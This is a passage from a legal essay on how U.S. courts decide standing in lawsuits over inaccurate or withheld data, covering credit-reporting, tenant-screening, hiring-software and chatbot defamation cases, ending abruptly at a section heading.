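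Who counts as an outsider depends on where the error began. In *Ewing v. MED-1 Solutions, LLC* (2022), Judge St. Eve of the Seventh Circuit decided two cases under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which requires collectors to tell credit agencies when a consumer disputes a debt. Laura Ewing had faxed a dispute letter, but a receptionist forwarded it to the wrong department. September Webster's lawyer had faxed one to a number that the collector had stopped monitoring but never disconnected, so the line still sent confirmations. Both collectors reported the debts to TransUnion without mentioning a dispute. They argued that the women were like the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion*, because nothing showed that the agency had passed the reports to a lender. St. Eve called this a red herring, because the collectors had made the false statements and TransUnion was itself the third party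 that received them.

By that reasoning, a data broker that sends a false criminal record to a scoring firm has disseminated it (passed it to an outsider), so the job applicant can sue even if no employer ever buys the score. If the scoring firm makes the same error itself by confusing two people with the same name, the applicant faces the same danger but can't sue until the firm sells a report, because the error is still internal.

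Some courts require only that the inaccurate data was shared with a third party. In *Santos v. Experian*, more than 2.1 million people had credit reports with inaccurate status dates. The named plaintiffs' scores had not fallen, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, but Experian had shared their reports with third parties, and the Eleventh Circuit found standing. LexBlog describes the ruling as treating the false reporting itself as the injury. The same court applied the strictest version of the historical test in *Hunstein*.

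### What the recipient has to notice

Marco Fernandez returned from a Navy deployment in 2018 and applied to rent an apartment in Maryland. The landlord bought a report on him from RentGrow, a tenant-screening company. The report recommended rejecting him because of criminal records from California, and it also listed one "possible match in OFAC name search". OFAC is the Treasury office that keeps the list at issue in *TransUnion*. RentGrow flagged anyone whose first and last names each came within a letter or two of a name on the list. The supposed match was Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana of Zapopan, Mexico, who was seven years older. The landlord turned Fernandez down, then accepted him two days later after he explained that the criminal records were not his.

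Fernandez sued over both errors, but only the OFAC alert came before the Fourth Circuit. Porsche Kemp, the property manager who had reviewed his report, testified that she was not sure what OFAC was and did not know whether she had ever looked at that section of a report. The trial judge thought this irrelevant because RentGrow had sent the alert to the landlord. Judge Rushing disagreed in *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024), holding that a third party must have "read and understood, or otherwise considered" the false information before it can damage a reputation. She relied on the old defamation rule that a libel in a foreign language counts only if the recipient understands it, and on the distinction in *TransUnion* between reading a document and merely processing it.

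Rushing added that once a third party has understood the accusation, the plaintiff does not have to show that he lost the apartment because of it. She also accepted that courts can often infer that a business reads the reports it pays for, but Kemp's testimony defeated that inference. Judge Paul Niemeyer joined the opinion but called the case "a close call".

Fernandez lost, in effect, because the manager did not know an acronym. His standing depended on how a stranger read reports, which he could learn only by suing and which will differ from one landlord to the next. RentGrow had argued that this variation made a class action unworkable, and the Fourth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider whether the case could proceed as one. The rule may be less of an obstacle at the start of a lawsuit. Hinshaw's *David Schultz Analyzes Ruling on Standing and Reasonable Procedures in Mixed-File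 FCRA* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, refused to dismiss a claim against a reseller of credit reports over a mixed file, which combines two people's records.

A mixed file also led to the Ninth Circuit's ruling of January 9, 2026. James Healy applied for life insurance in April 2020, and the insurer asked a company called Milliman for his medical history. Milliman marks the records it finds red, yellow or green according to the insurer's criteria. A red flag means the insurer should decline the application without reviewing it. Healy was healthy, but his report contained another person's records, with red flags for liver disease, diabetes and other conditions. The insurer refused him. Milliman sometimes uses "fuzzy matching", which accepts records under a similar name even if they have a different social security number.

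Healy's lawyers found 311,226 reports that contained a mismatched number and at least one red or yellow flag. The trial judge dismissed the class claim because a mismatch does not prove that the medical records are wrong. Someone may have transposed two digits, for instance. In *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* (2026), Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with Milliman that every class member needs evidence of standing by summary judgment, but held that circumstantial evidence is enough if a jury could reasonably infer from the mismatches that the reports were wrong. He left the trial judge to decide whether a jury could do so here. If each report concerned a different person and Milliman broke the law wilfully, statutory damages would be between about $31 million and $311 million.

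The ruling helps people whom an automated system has misjudged, because a pattern in the operator's data may replace thousands of individual accounts, but only if the operator keeps that data. If Milliman had not stored both Social Security numbers, Healy's lawyers could not have counted the mismatches.

### Time, money and distress

People who discover an error usually spend time and money trying to fix it. Jessica Nelson found four mistakes in her Experian file: a misspelled maiden name, her mother's address, her lawyer's address and a variation of her social security number. She wrote to Experian three times and spent about $20 on certified mail. In *Nelson v. Experian Information Solutions Inc* (2025), Judge Brasher held for the Eleventh Circuit that these costs did not give her standing. He reasoned that the errors had not harmed her, since she did not claim that Experian had shown them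 to anyone, and that she could not create an injury by paying to correct them, because then anyone could gain standing by mailing a letter.

Earlier plaintiffs in the same circuit had relied on the time and money they spent on corrections. Brasher distinguished their cases because the errors had already reached creditors or lowered a credit score. He also rejected Nelson's fear of identity theft, which could happen only if Experian sent out the wrong addresses, a lender mailed an offer to one of them, and a thief found it there.

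The reasoning is consistent, but it means that a consumer who catches an error before any lender sees it has a weaker claim than one who notices only afterward, even though an accuracy law should encourage early correction.

The Seventh Circuit has been more willing to count lost time and money as harm, at least in debt-collection cases. ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit determines time, effort and cost support FDCPA standing* (2023) describes a ruling in favour of Yvonne Mack, who had spent time and money disputing a credit card debt. The two decisions may be compatible, because a collector who wants money pressures a consumer to respond, whereas nobody was demanding anything from Nelson.

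Distress is harder to rely on as a concrete harm. Demona Freeman had made up her missed mortgage payments through a bankruptcy plan, but her loan servicer, Ocwen, kept treating her as in default. It called her more than 12 times in a month and sent agents to her door about once a week for nearly three years, and the bank began a second foreclosure. In *Freeman v. Ocwen Loan Servicing, LLC* (2024), Judge Kirsch held that fear and stress do not count as concrete harm without physical symptoms or a medical diagnosis. Freeman lost partly because the trial judge had excluded her medical records and proof of legal fees, so a better-prepared plaintiff with the same story might have won.

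The Eleventh Circuit (2025) applied *Nelson* to a plaintiff who worried about how a school would treat a report, though the school had not made any decision. Casemine's *No Third-Party Dissemination and Self-Imposed Decisions Do Not Create Article III Standing* explains that distress from the plaintiff's own decision did not create standing either. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether distress at learning of a serious unshared error could be an injury in itself. Neither ruling settles that question, and Nelson had not claimed any distress.

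### Whether software counts as a reader

If a third party must understand a false record, it is unclear whether a company meets that requirement when its software receives the record and acts on it. The Seventh Circuit has come closest to addressing this question, but its judges have suggested different answers.

In *Ewing*, the court concluded that TransUnion had understood the collectors' reports. TransUnion had added the debts to the women's files, and evidence showed that it considered disputes when it assessed their creditworthiness. St. Eve did not mention any employee who had read either file. She treated reading as a traditional sign of understanding that helps distinguish a person who grasps a message from one who merely passes it on.

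Judge Kolar went a little further in *Michael Wood v. Security Credit Services, LLC* (2025). Michael Wood's lender reported disputes to credit agencies in two-letter codes, such as XB for one still under investigation. A collector bought his debt and reported it to the agencies without indicating a dispute. Kolar wrote that proving a credit agency's understanding is not difficult. It was enough that Equifax had included the debt in Wood's reports and that a disputed debt lowers a credit score less than an undisputed one, a test that software alone could satisfy.

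Less than two months later, Judge Easterbrook, who had sat with Kolar on that case, wrote an opinion that seems to contradict it, *Thomas v. LVNV Funding, LLC* (2025). Valerie Thomas had disputed a debt of $187, and the collector took 29 days to tell TransUnion. A jury awarded her $250. Easterbrook threw out the award and wrote that "robotic access to information does not show defamation". In his view, data in a computer's memory cannot harm a reputation until a person understands them. He attributed the point to *Freeman*. In that case, Kirsch had found no proof that anyone understood the false default, although two lenders had requested reports containing it and a third had refused Freeman a loan. But Kirsch's opinion does not mention robots or software.

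Easterbrook did not need the remark to decide the case, because Thomas had offered no evidence of any injury. Five businesses had made "soft inquiries" about her file during the 29 days, but her lawyers never established what TransUnion sent back. Easterbrook listed things she might have proved, including a lower credit score or a higher insurance quote. He therefore seems to have accepted that an automated decision can cause a financial injury, even if it cannot damage a reputation.

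In the RentGrow case, Rushing wrote that the OFAC alert could have harmed Fernandez even if nobody at the landlord's office had read it, as long as it "negatively factored into an assessment" that the landlord considered. It had not, because RentGrow's accept-or-reject recommendation ignored OFAC matches. She had in mind a landlord who looks at a score without knowing what went into it. She did not discuss software that calculates the score and then rejects the applicant without anyone looking at the score or the information behind it.

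No federal appeals court appears to have decided a case whose outcome depended on whether inaccurate data can cause concrete harm if no one read it. *Healy* could have raised the question, because Milliman uses red flags to tell insurers not to bother reviewing an application, but the parties argued about whether the records were wrong, not about who had read them. According to LexBlog, when *Spokeo* returned from the Supreme Court in 2017, the Ninth Circuit held that it was irrelevant whether an employer had considered the false information. That holding is hard to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's approach, and *TransUnion* may have undermined the holding.

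The argument against counting software as a reader is that a reputation is the opinion other people hold of someone, and a program has no opinion of anyone. If processing data counted as publishing it, every transfer between two companies' servers could give someone grounds to sue. Rushing notes that in *Hunstein* the Eleventh Circuit found no evidence that the mailing vendor had perceived the debtor's information. On this view, an applicant rejected by software should sue over the lost job rather than for defamation.

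But she often cannot prove that a false flag lost her the job, since it may move her from tenth to fortieth on a list she never sees. The old law of defamation also protected more than feelings or opinions. Rushing herself quotes a legal historian who described the injury as "loss of credit or fame", and a program that marks down an applicant takes away her credit in a fairly literal sense. If the rule recognised only human readers, an employer's suppliers would also be less exposed to lawsuits as the employer replaced its recruiters with software.

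The more sensible distinction is between software that stores or forwards a statement and software that uses it to judge the person. It fits the results in *Ewing* and *Wood*, and it excludes claims about mailing vendors and backup copies. It would not make such cases easy. Wood could show how disputes affect credit scores, but a job applicant would have to show how a private hiring model treats a flag, which perhaps only the vendor knows.

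### A worked example

Suppose a firm that scores job applicants wrongly flags 1,000 of them as having a criminal record. It sends 200 of the flags to employers. Software alone processes 150 of those, and people see the other 50. Employers reject 20 of those 50 applicants because of the flag. Assume that the firm wilfully broke its duty of accuracy, that everyone who saw a flag understood it, and that the applicants claim statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 each.

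| What makes the injury concrete | People who can claim | Total statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| The false flag exists | 1,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| The firm sent it to an employer | 200 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| A person understood it, or software counted it against the applicant | 50 to 200 | From $5,000–$50,000 to $20,000–$200,000 |
| A person understood it | 50 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
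| An employer rejected the applicant because of it | 20 | $2,000 to $20,000 |

The truck drivers argued for the top row, and *TransUnion* rules it out. The trial judge in the RentGrow case adopted the second. The third gives a range because some of the employers' programs might store the flag without using it. *Ewing*, *Wood* and Rushing's comment about assessments support the third row, while Easterbrook's remark supports the fourth. The last row is stricter than the rule in any of these cases, although the 20 rejected applicants could choose to claim their actual losses, which might far exceed $1,000.

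Suppose that employers' software, not people, rejected 20 of the 150 applicants. Those 20 lost jobs, which is a concrete injury on any view. If they could trace their rejections to the flag, 70 people could then claim a total of $7,000 to $70,000, even under Easterbrook's approach.

The 800 people whose flags never left the firm cannot recover damages in federal court unless the error harmed them in some other way, however a court rules on machine readers. That ruling would affect up to 150 people, who could claim $15,000 to $150,000 in total. For a firm with a million wrong flags in the same proportions, those claims could total $15 million to $150 million.

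### Falsehoods from chatbots

Chatbots rarely raise this problem, because their answers usually appear on somebody's screen. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Riehl had read and understood the accusation, so Walters would probably have had standing even under the Fourth Circuit's rule.

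Walters lost on the merits in May 2025. The Georgia state judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. The judge also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault and could not recover damages. Riehl had not believed the answer, which weakens a claim for damage to reputation, but Rushing's test for standing requires only that the reader understood it.

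A similar case stopped in October 2024, when a federal judge in Maryland sent it to arbitration. Microsoft's Bing search engine had merged information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. Healy suffered the same kind of mix-up, but in Battle's case anyone who searched for the name could see it.

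Standing could still be an obstacle in two situations. In the first, a man asks a chatbot about himself and shows nobody the false answer. Defamation law has never treated a statement as published if only its subject read it. In the second, a company's hiring software queries the chatbot about him and ranks him on the reply. His case then depends on whether software counts as a reader.

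## Information withheld from the people entitled to it

The FCRA relies on companies to keep accurate records, but it also lets people check those records. A consumer can ask a reporting company for her file, and an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background report must first give him a copy. Without the copy, the applicant may not learn that there was anything to correct or explain.

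An informational injury is the harm a person suffers when someone withholds information that a law entitles her to receive. It suits complaints about opaque AI processes better than reputational harm does, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that a hidden record was false or that anybody read it. Federal courts recognised this injury decades before *TransUnion*, but they now disagree about whether the missing information must also have made a difference to the plaintiff.

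### From apartments to donor lists

In 1978 Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, asked about apartments at two complexes in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. The owner, Havens Realty, told her that none were available, but told R. Kent Willis, a white man, that some were. Both were testers, people who pose as customers to find out whether a business discriminates. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to tell a person, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is not. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Coleman could sue, because the Act gave her a right to truthful information and Havens had lied to her. It did not matter that she had expected the lie and did not intend to rent. Willis had no claim of this kind, because Havens had told him the truth.

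*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) concerned information that the government kept from everyone. The Justice Department was consulting an American Bar Association committee about potential nominees for federal judgeships. The Washington Legal Foundation and the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted to see the committee's reports and minutes and attend its meetings. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which gives the public access to the work of outside groups that advise the government. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was enough of an injury to let them sue. It compared the groups to people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), who need to show only that they asked and were refused. The groups lost on the merits because the Court decided that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not cover the committee.

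In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters who opposed the views of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, argued that it was a political committee under election law and so had to publish its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission dismissed their complaint. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the voters could challenge the dismissal in court, because the information would help them judge candidates. It held that an injury can be concrete even if millions of other voters share it. In 1974 the Court had ruled that a taxpayer could not sue to have the CIA's spending published. He had relied on a clause of the Constitution, whereas the voters in *Akins* relied on a statute that entitled them to the information.

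The voters and the advocacy groups could all name a use for the information, but Coleman could do so only if gathering evidence of discrimination counts as a use.

### A remark in TransUnion

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court did not overrule any of these decisions. The federal government, as a friend of the court, had suggested that the class suffered an informational injury because the company's mailings were defective. The majority briefly rejected this, saying that only the format was wrong, that the consumers had identified no "downstream consequences" (further bad effects), and that the earlier cases involved public-disclosure laws, which entitle everyone to certain information. It also quoted an Eleventh Circuit decision about debt-collection letters, which had held that an informational injury with no adverse effects cannot satisfy Article III.

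Any of these reasons would have been enough, so lower courts have had to guess which one mattered. If it was the format, the remark about consequences doesn't apply to someone who received nothing. If it was the type of law, a voter can still demand donor lists without proving consequences, but a job applicant who wants her own report must prove them. If a plaintiff must always show consequences, Coleman's win is hard to explain.

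Harvard Law Review's *Recent Case*, a comment on a 2023 hotel lawsuit, tries to reconcile all the decisions. It treats discrimination as the adverse effect in *Havens*, since the lie Coleman heard was itself an act of racial bias. It also suggests that informational injuries might not need a historical analogue, because the *TransUnion* majority wrote that harms with a traditional counterpart are "chief among" the intangible injuries that count, which leaves room for others. The discrimination argument explains *Havens* well, but it would do little for people who sue under the FCRA, because that law requires employers to hand over reports whether or not they discriminate.

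### What the appeals courts ask for

RealPage sells reports on prospective tenants to landlords. Michael Kelly and Karriem Bey, whose rental applications had failed, asked the company for their files. The reports they received contained errors and did not name the private vendor that had supplied the public records. The FCRA requires a reporting company to disclose its sources to a consumer who asks. In *Kelly v. RealPage Inc.* (2022), the Third Circuit held that a plaintiff must show that the defendant left out information the law entitled him to, that the omission had adverse effects, and that those effects relate to the interest Congress wanted to protect. Kelly and Bey met this test because they could not easily correct an error at its source without knowing the source. The court did not require them to prove that a correction would have got them an apartment.

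The Fourth Circuit had reached the opposite result under the same provision in *Dreher v. Experian* (2017). Experian had named a defunct credit card company as the source of a debt instead of the firm that now handled the account. The court threw out an award of about $11.7 million to a class of consumers because the named plaintiff could not show that the right name would have affected his credit report or his efforts to correct it. The two decisions are compatible if the test is whether the missing name would have helped.

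The clearest conflict is over job applicants who never received a proper copy of their background report. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), an employer withdrew a job offer after a background check without first giving the applicant the report. The Seventh Circuit held that she had standing because she had lost the chance to respond. She did not have to show that the report was wrong or that the employer would have changed its mind, because losing a chance at a benefit can be a concrete injury.

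Thomas Merck had a similar complaint. In 2016 he applied for an entry-level job at a Walmart in Coshocton, Ohio, and received an offer that depended on a background check. He answered on a form that he had no past convictions, having forgotten a misdemeanor from about fifteen years earlier. A vendor found it and, following Walmart's policy, scored him "Not Competitive" because he had not disclosed it. The report sent to Walmart contained a code, R3, for failure to disclose. Merck's copy showed the conviction and the score but not the code. When Walmart withdrew the offer, he assumed the conviction was the reason. He learned about the code in March 2019, through a separate lawsuit against the vendor.

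Judge McKeague held for the Sixth Circuit in *Thomas Merck v. Walmart, Inc* (2024) that Merck had no standing. He assumed that Walmart should have given Merck an identical copy, and accepted that the code was relevant to him. But he required evidence that Merck could have used the code to gain something or avoid a harm. Under Walmart's policy, an applicant in Merck's position could only reapply, so no explanation from Merck would have saved the offer. Merck did apply twice more that year and got no interview, but Walmart kept application data for only sixty days, and there was no evidence that the first rejection had affected the later ones. Merck then disclosed the conviction to a different employer and got that job, with no gap in his employment.

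McKeague described evidence that might have changed the result. Merck could have shown that he avoided applying elsewhere because he thought the conviction would disqualify him, or that he stayed unemployed longer than he otherwise would have. He might also have done better at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when allegations are enough. That partly explains the difference from *Robertson*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on the pleadings. But the Seventh Circuit also protected the chance to explain in itself, while the Sixth asked whether an explanation would have achieved anything.

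Merck also offered due process as a historical analogue. The government must usually give a public employee notice and a hearing before it takes away a job, and he argued that the FCRA gives applicants something similar. McKeague agreed that the notice "certainly feels like due process", but held that only the state can create the kind of property interest that due process protects. Merck then compared his claim to one against a party who hides an important fact in a business deal. McKeague replied that such claims protect people whom a falsehood or silence draws into a transaction, and that Walmart was not trying to draw Merck into one. The Sixth Circuit would reject the same arguments from an applicant turned down by a private employer's scoring software.

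The ruling rewards inflexible policies, because Walmart won partly on the ground that its policy left no room for explanations. An employer whose software automatically rejects every low scorer, with no appeal, could likewise argue that the report could not have helped any of them get the job. That would be true, but it would be true because the employer refused to consider explanations.

The Second Circuit focuses on what the plaintiff wanted the information for. In *Harty v. West Point Realty* (2022), a man who used a wheelchair complained that a hotel's website did not describe its accessible rooms. The court held that he needed an interest in using the information beyond bringing a lawsuit, and it found no standing because he had no plans to visit the area. The Seventh Circuit had applied similar reasoning in *Casillas v. Madison Avenue Associates* (2019), an opinion by then-Judge Amy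 Coney Barrett. A debt collector had failed to tell a woman that she must dispute her debt in writing to get the law's full protection, but she did not say that she had considered disputing it. Unlike the applicant in *Robertson*, she had not lost an opportunity she wanted.

The Fourth Circuit required the least from plaintiffs in *Laufer v. Naranda Hotels* (2023), the hotel case that the Harvard Law Review comment discusses. Deborah Laufer, a tester with a disability who had no wish to book a room, found six booking websites that listed a Baltimore hotel without the required accessibility information. The court held that someone who receives none of the required information need not show downstream consequences, because the plaintiffs in *Havens*, *Public Citizen* and *Akins* only had to seek the information and fail to get it. The Supreme Court took up another of Laufer's cases, *Acheson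 Hotels v. Laufer*, but dismissed it as moot in December 2023 without deciding whether testers have standing.

The choice of test can determine the size of a class action. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants on the basis of background reports and wilfully withholds every report. Of those applicants, 4,000 would have responded to their reports if they had seen them, and a response could have changed the outcome for 200 of them. Each applicant with standing can claim $100 to $1,000 under the FCRA.

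| What the applicant must show | Applicants with standing | Total statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| The employer withheld the report (*Naranda*) | 10,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| She would have used it to respond (*Robertson*) | 4,000 | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Her response could have helped her (*Merck*) | 200 | $20,000 to $200,000 |

The totals are also correct only if each applicant can prove which group she belongs to. Under *Merck*, proving this may require evidence of how the employer would have reacted to thousands of explanations it never heard.

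### Pay ranges in job adverts

All these laws are fairly old. The nearest thing to a test of a modern transparency law is *Floyd v. Insight Global LLC* (2024). Since January 2023, Washington State has required employers with at least 15 workers to include a pay range in each job advert. The plaintiffs applied to Insight Global, a staffing company, through adverts that they said had no pay range, and sued on behalf of other applicants. They complained only that they had applied without knowing what the job paid. Nobody had misreported anything about them or published their private data.

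Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal court in Seattle, held that the missing pay range was not an injury in itself. The omission could harm someone who applied in good faith and wanted the job, for example by wasting her time or weakening her position in a salary negotiation. The plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not alleged enough to show that they were such applicants. Rothstein eventually sent the case back to state court, where it had begun.

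This is a lower bar than the one in *Merck*, because a sincere applicant did not have to prove that she would have negotiated a higher salary. The sincerity requirement also addresses a reasonable worry about people who apply for dozens of jobs only to collect statutory damages. Courts could apply much the same test to a law requiring employers to disclose their use of scoring software, letting anyone who seriously wanted the job sue. But applicants who receive no notice about scoring software see nothing unusual, while anyone who reads an advert can see that the pay range is missing.

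### Information owed to everyone

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency, such as a Labor Department report on hiring software, without giving a reason. Under the usual rule, which the Supreme Court repeated in *Public Citizen*, a requester can sue if the agency refuses. The contrast with *Merck* is odd, because there a man who had lost a job offer had to prove what he could have done with the missing part of his own background report. One justification for the difference is that a FOIA requester has asked and been refused, while many people who should receive a notice never wanted it. That justification does not fit Merck, who had phoned to find out why he was "Not Competitive".

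EPIC used these laws against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress created in 2018 that was shaping federal AI policy. The commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, met in private. EPIC asked for its records and for access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that FOIA applied to the commission. In June 2020 he held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied too, rejecting the government's argument that one body could not be subject to both. Neither ruling depended on what EPIC would have done with the records. However, neither law gives the public access to a private company's own files, and FOIA exempts trade secrets that companies give to an agency.

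Some courts now require plaintiffs to show that being denied information had downstream consequences, even under public-disclosure laws. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 lets the public inspect records of how states keep their voter rolls accurate. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit found that several civil rights groups lacked standing to demand the records of registered voters whom Texas suspected of being noncitizens. The Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative group, later lost two similar cases. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Group’s Bid to See More State Voter Data* reports that the first arose from a software error in Pennsylvania that let ineligible people register until officials discovered it in 2017. The foundation wanted to know what the state had done to remove those registrants. The Third Circuit found no concrete injury, and the Sixth Circuit found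 the same in a case over Michigan's records.

The foundation asked the Supreme Court to decide whether *TransUnion* governs lawsuits over public records. In the Pennsylvania case, it also asked whether *TransUnion* had overruled the older decisions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Schmidt*. The Court declined to hear the Michigan case on March 2, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Benson*. A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below, but it leaves requesters in those circuits with the stricter test. That result is hard to reconcile with the *TransUnion* opinion, which distinguished public-disclosure laws instead of applying the same rule to them.

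At the end of that month, Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) found "substantial confusion" over how *TransUnion* applies to FOIA and the advisory-committee law. Recent cases in Washington, D.C., have reached conflicting results. In 2025 the White House budget office took down a website that showed how it was releasing money to federal agencies, although Congress had required it to publish this information. Two watchdog groups, CREW and Protect Democracy, sued, and Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the office to restore the site. The office appealed, and Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a brief supporting the groups. It argued that the missing information gave them standing and that the office had misunderstood what makes an injury particular to a plaintiff.

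In March 2026 another judge in the same city dismissed a suit over federal webpages about climate change and environmental justice. The plaintiffs were nonprofit groups that had used the pages for advocacy and education, but *D.C. Federal Judge Dismisses Nonprofits’ Suit Over Shuttered Environmental Sites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found no injury in fact. A group can therefore lose even if it has used the information. Past use strengthens a group's claim to information only if a law requires the government to publish it.

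### Whether the test is circular

A plaintiff who must say what she would have done with information she hasn't seen seems to face an impossible task. Merck had learned about the R3 code in another lawsuit, and without that he couldn't have said that he would have asked about it. Someone who has never seen her hiring score can't say which part of it she would have challenged.

Courts have sometimes accepted that a plaintiff can explain why missing information matters without having seen it, because she usually knows what kind of information it is. The voters in *Akins* had not seen the donor lists, but the Supreme Court accepted that donor lists help people choose between candidates. Kelly and Bey did not need to know the name of RealPage's vendor to explain why they wanted it. An applicant can likewise say that she would have checked her report for errors, explained a gap in her employment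 or applied elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit was willing to infer such a response in *Syed v. M-I, LLC* (2017). An employer had asked a job applicant to authorise a background check on a form that also released the employer from liability. The FCRA requires the disclosure about the check to appear in a document by itself. The court inferred that the extra text had confused the applicant, and that he would not have signed if the form had been clear. He did not have to prove this because the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

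The circularity should largely disappear by summary judgment, since discovery will normally have given the plaintiff the missing document. She must still prove what would have happened if she had received it in time, and the defendant holds most of the evidence about that. In Merck's case, the evidence was largely Walmart's policies and an employee's testimony. A court could reduce the problem by asking only, as Rothstein did in *Floyd*, whether the information would have been useful to a sincere applicant. That test would still exclude people with no interest in the information.

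### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler, one of the two applicants suing the hiring platform Eightfold, has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold's software compares an applicant's skills and past jobs with the employer's requirements, then calculates what Eightfold calls a "Match Score" from tens of millions of earlier applications whose outcomes are known. Kistler says nobody gave her a separate notice that a report would be prepared, or a copy of the report before PayPal turned her down.

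She would have difficulty bringing an accuracy claim, because she can't point to an error in a report she hasn't seen. Parts of the report may also be impossible to prove false. Akin Gump notes that the software allegedly labels some applicants "team player" or "introvert". A claim for withheld information wouldn't require her to prove an error, because the FCRA's duties to notify applicants and give them copies apply to accurate reports too.

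The main dispute so far is whether the FCRA applies. The plaintiffs argue that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege the opposite in their complaint, citing Eightfold's privacy policy, which describes building profiles with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

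ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that the source of the data could be decisive, because a court may see the software as an internal tool if most of the data comes from the employer. The law firm adds that a score is not exempt from the Act merely because an algorithm produced it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view in 2024 guidance, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025.

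Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by the end of that month, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and she appears not to have ruled since. The law firm writes that, under the plaintiffs' theory, they need to show only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the Act's procedures. That fairly describes the statute, but in federal court the plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury.

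On that question the judge would assume that the plaintiffs are right about the FCRA, as McKeague did for Merck. Kistler can then say that she would have used a copy to correct mistakes or explain her experience before PayPal decided. That should probably be enough at this stage under *Syed*, which comes from the appeals court that covers California. *Merck* would be a greater threat later, because PayPal might testify that its recruiters never reconsider a low score, and Kistler would need evidence that they sometimes do.

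She also has a causation problem that Merck did not, because she is suing the vendor and not the employer. The employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her. Eightfold's alleged breach came earlier. The Act allows a reporting agency to supply a report for hiring only if the employer certifies that it has notified the applicant and will give her a copy before any rejection. The plaintiffs say Eightfold never obtained these certifications. They will have to connect that failure to the copies they did not receive, presumably by arguing that PayPal would have kept its promise if Eightfold had required one.

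Eightfold may have little to gain from raising any of this now. It moved the case from state to federal court, so it has the burden of showing that the case belongs there. Gonzalez Rogers must make sure the plaintiffs have standing even if neither side disputes it. If they don't, federal law requires her to return the case to the California court where it began, and Eightfold would have to defend the same claims there.

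## Skipped assessments and the right to a procedure

Many laws require officials to take certain steps before they make a decision, such as holding a hearing, inviting public comments or studying the likely effects. A procedural injury is the harm of being denied one of these steps. It often overlaps with informational injury, because skipping a study usually also denies people the document it would have produced. Suppose a city must assess its facial recognition cameras before it switches them on, but never does. A researcher who wanted to read the assessment has lost information, while a man whom the cameras later mistake for a burglar has lost the chance that an assessment would have led the city to buy a better system, or none.

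The researcher must show that a law entitles her to the document and, in many courts, that she has a use for it. The man must show that the assessment was meant to protect a concrete interest of his, but he doesn't have to show what it would have found. His task is therefore easier than that of Thomas Merck, who lost because he couldn't show what he would have gained from the code missing from his background report.

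### The neighbour of the dam

The rule comes from footnote 7 of *Lujan*. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, and an appeals court had concluded that anyone could therefore challenge a skipped consultation. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, but Justice Scalia accepted in the footnote that procedural rights are "special". He gave the example of a federal agency that licenses a dam without preparing the environmental impact statement the law requires. Someone who lives at the other end of the country can't sue, but someone who lives beside the site can, even if she can't show that the statement would have changed the agency's decision and even if the dam will take many years to build.

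The footnote relaxes two of the usual requirements, that the harm be imminent and that a ruling be likely to remedy it. Without this exception, an agency could skip a study and then defeat the neighbour's lawsuit by pointing out that nobody can prove what the study would have found.

She must still show that the dam threatens something of hers. The court will overlook uncertainty about whether the study would have stopped the dam, but not about whether the dam would flood her land. Scalia added in the next footnote that the procedure must be designed to protect the interest she relies on. She probably could not sue, for example, because the agency broke a rule about how it stores builders' bids.

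Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that some procedures are so closely tied to preventing harm that violating them can be enough to show a likely injury. Scalia replied that the dissent could not cite a case in which the Court had found standing on that basis. Blackmun's argument fits software testing fairly well, since an untested benefits formula is more likely to contain mistakes than a tested one. But under the majority's rule, only people whose benefits the formula might affect can use that extra risk to support standing.

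### A right to comment on logging

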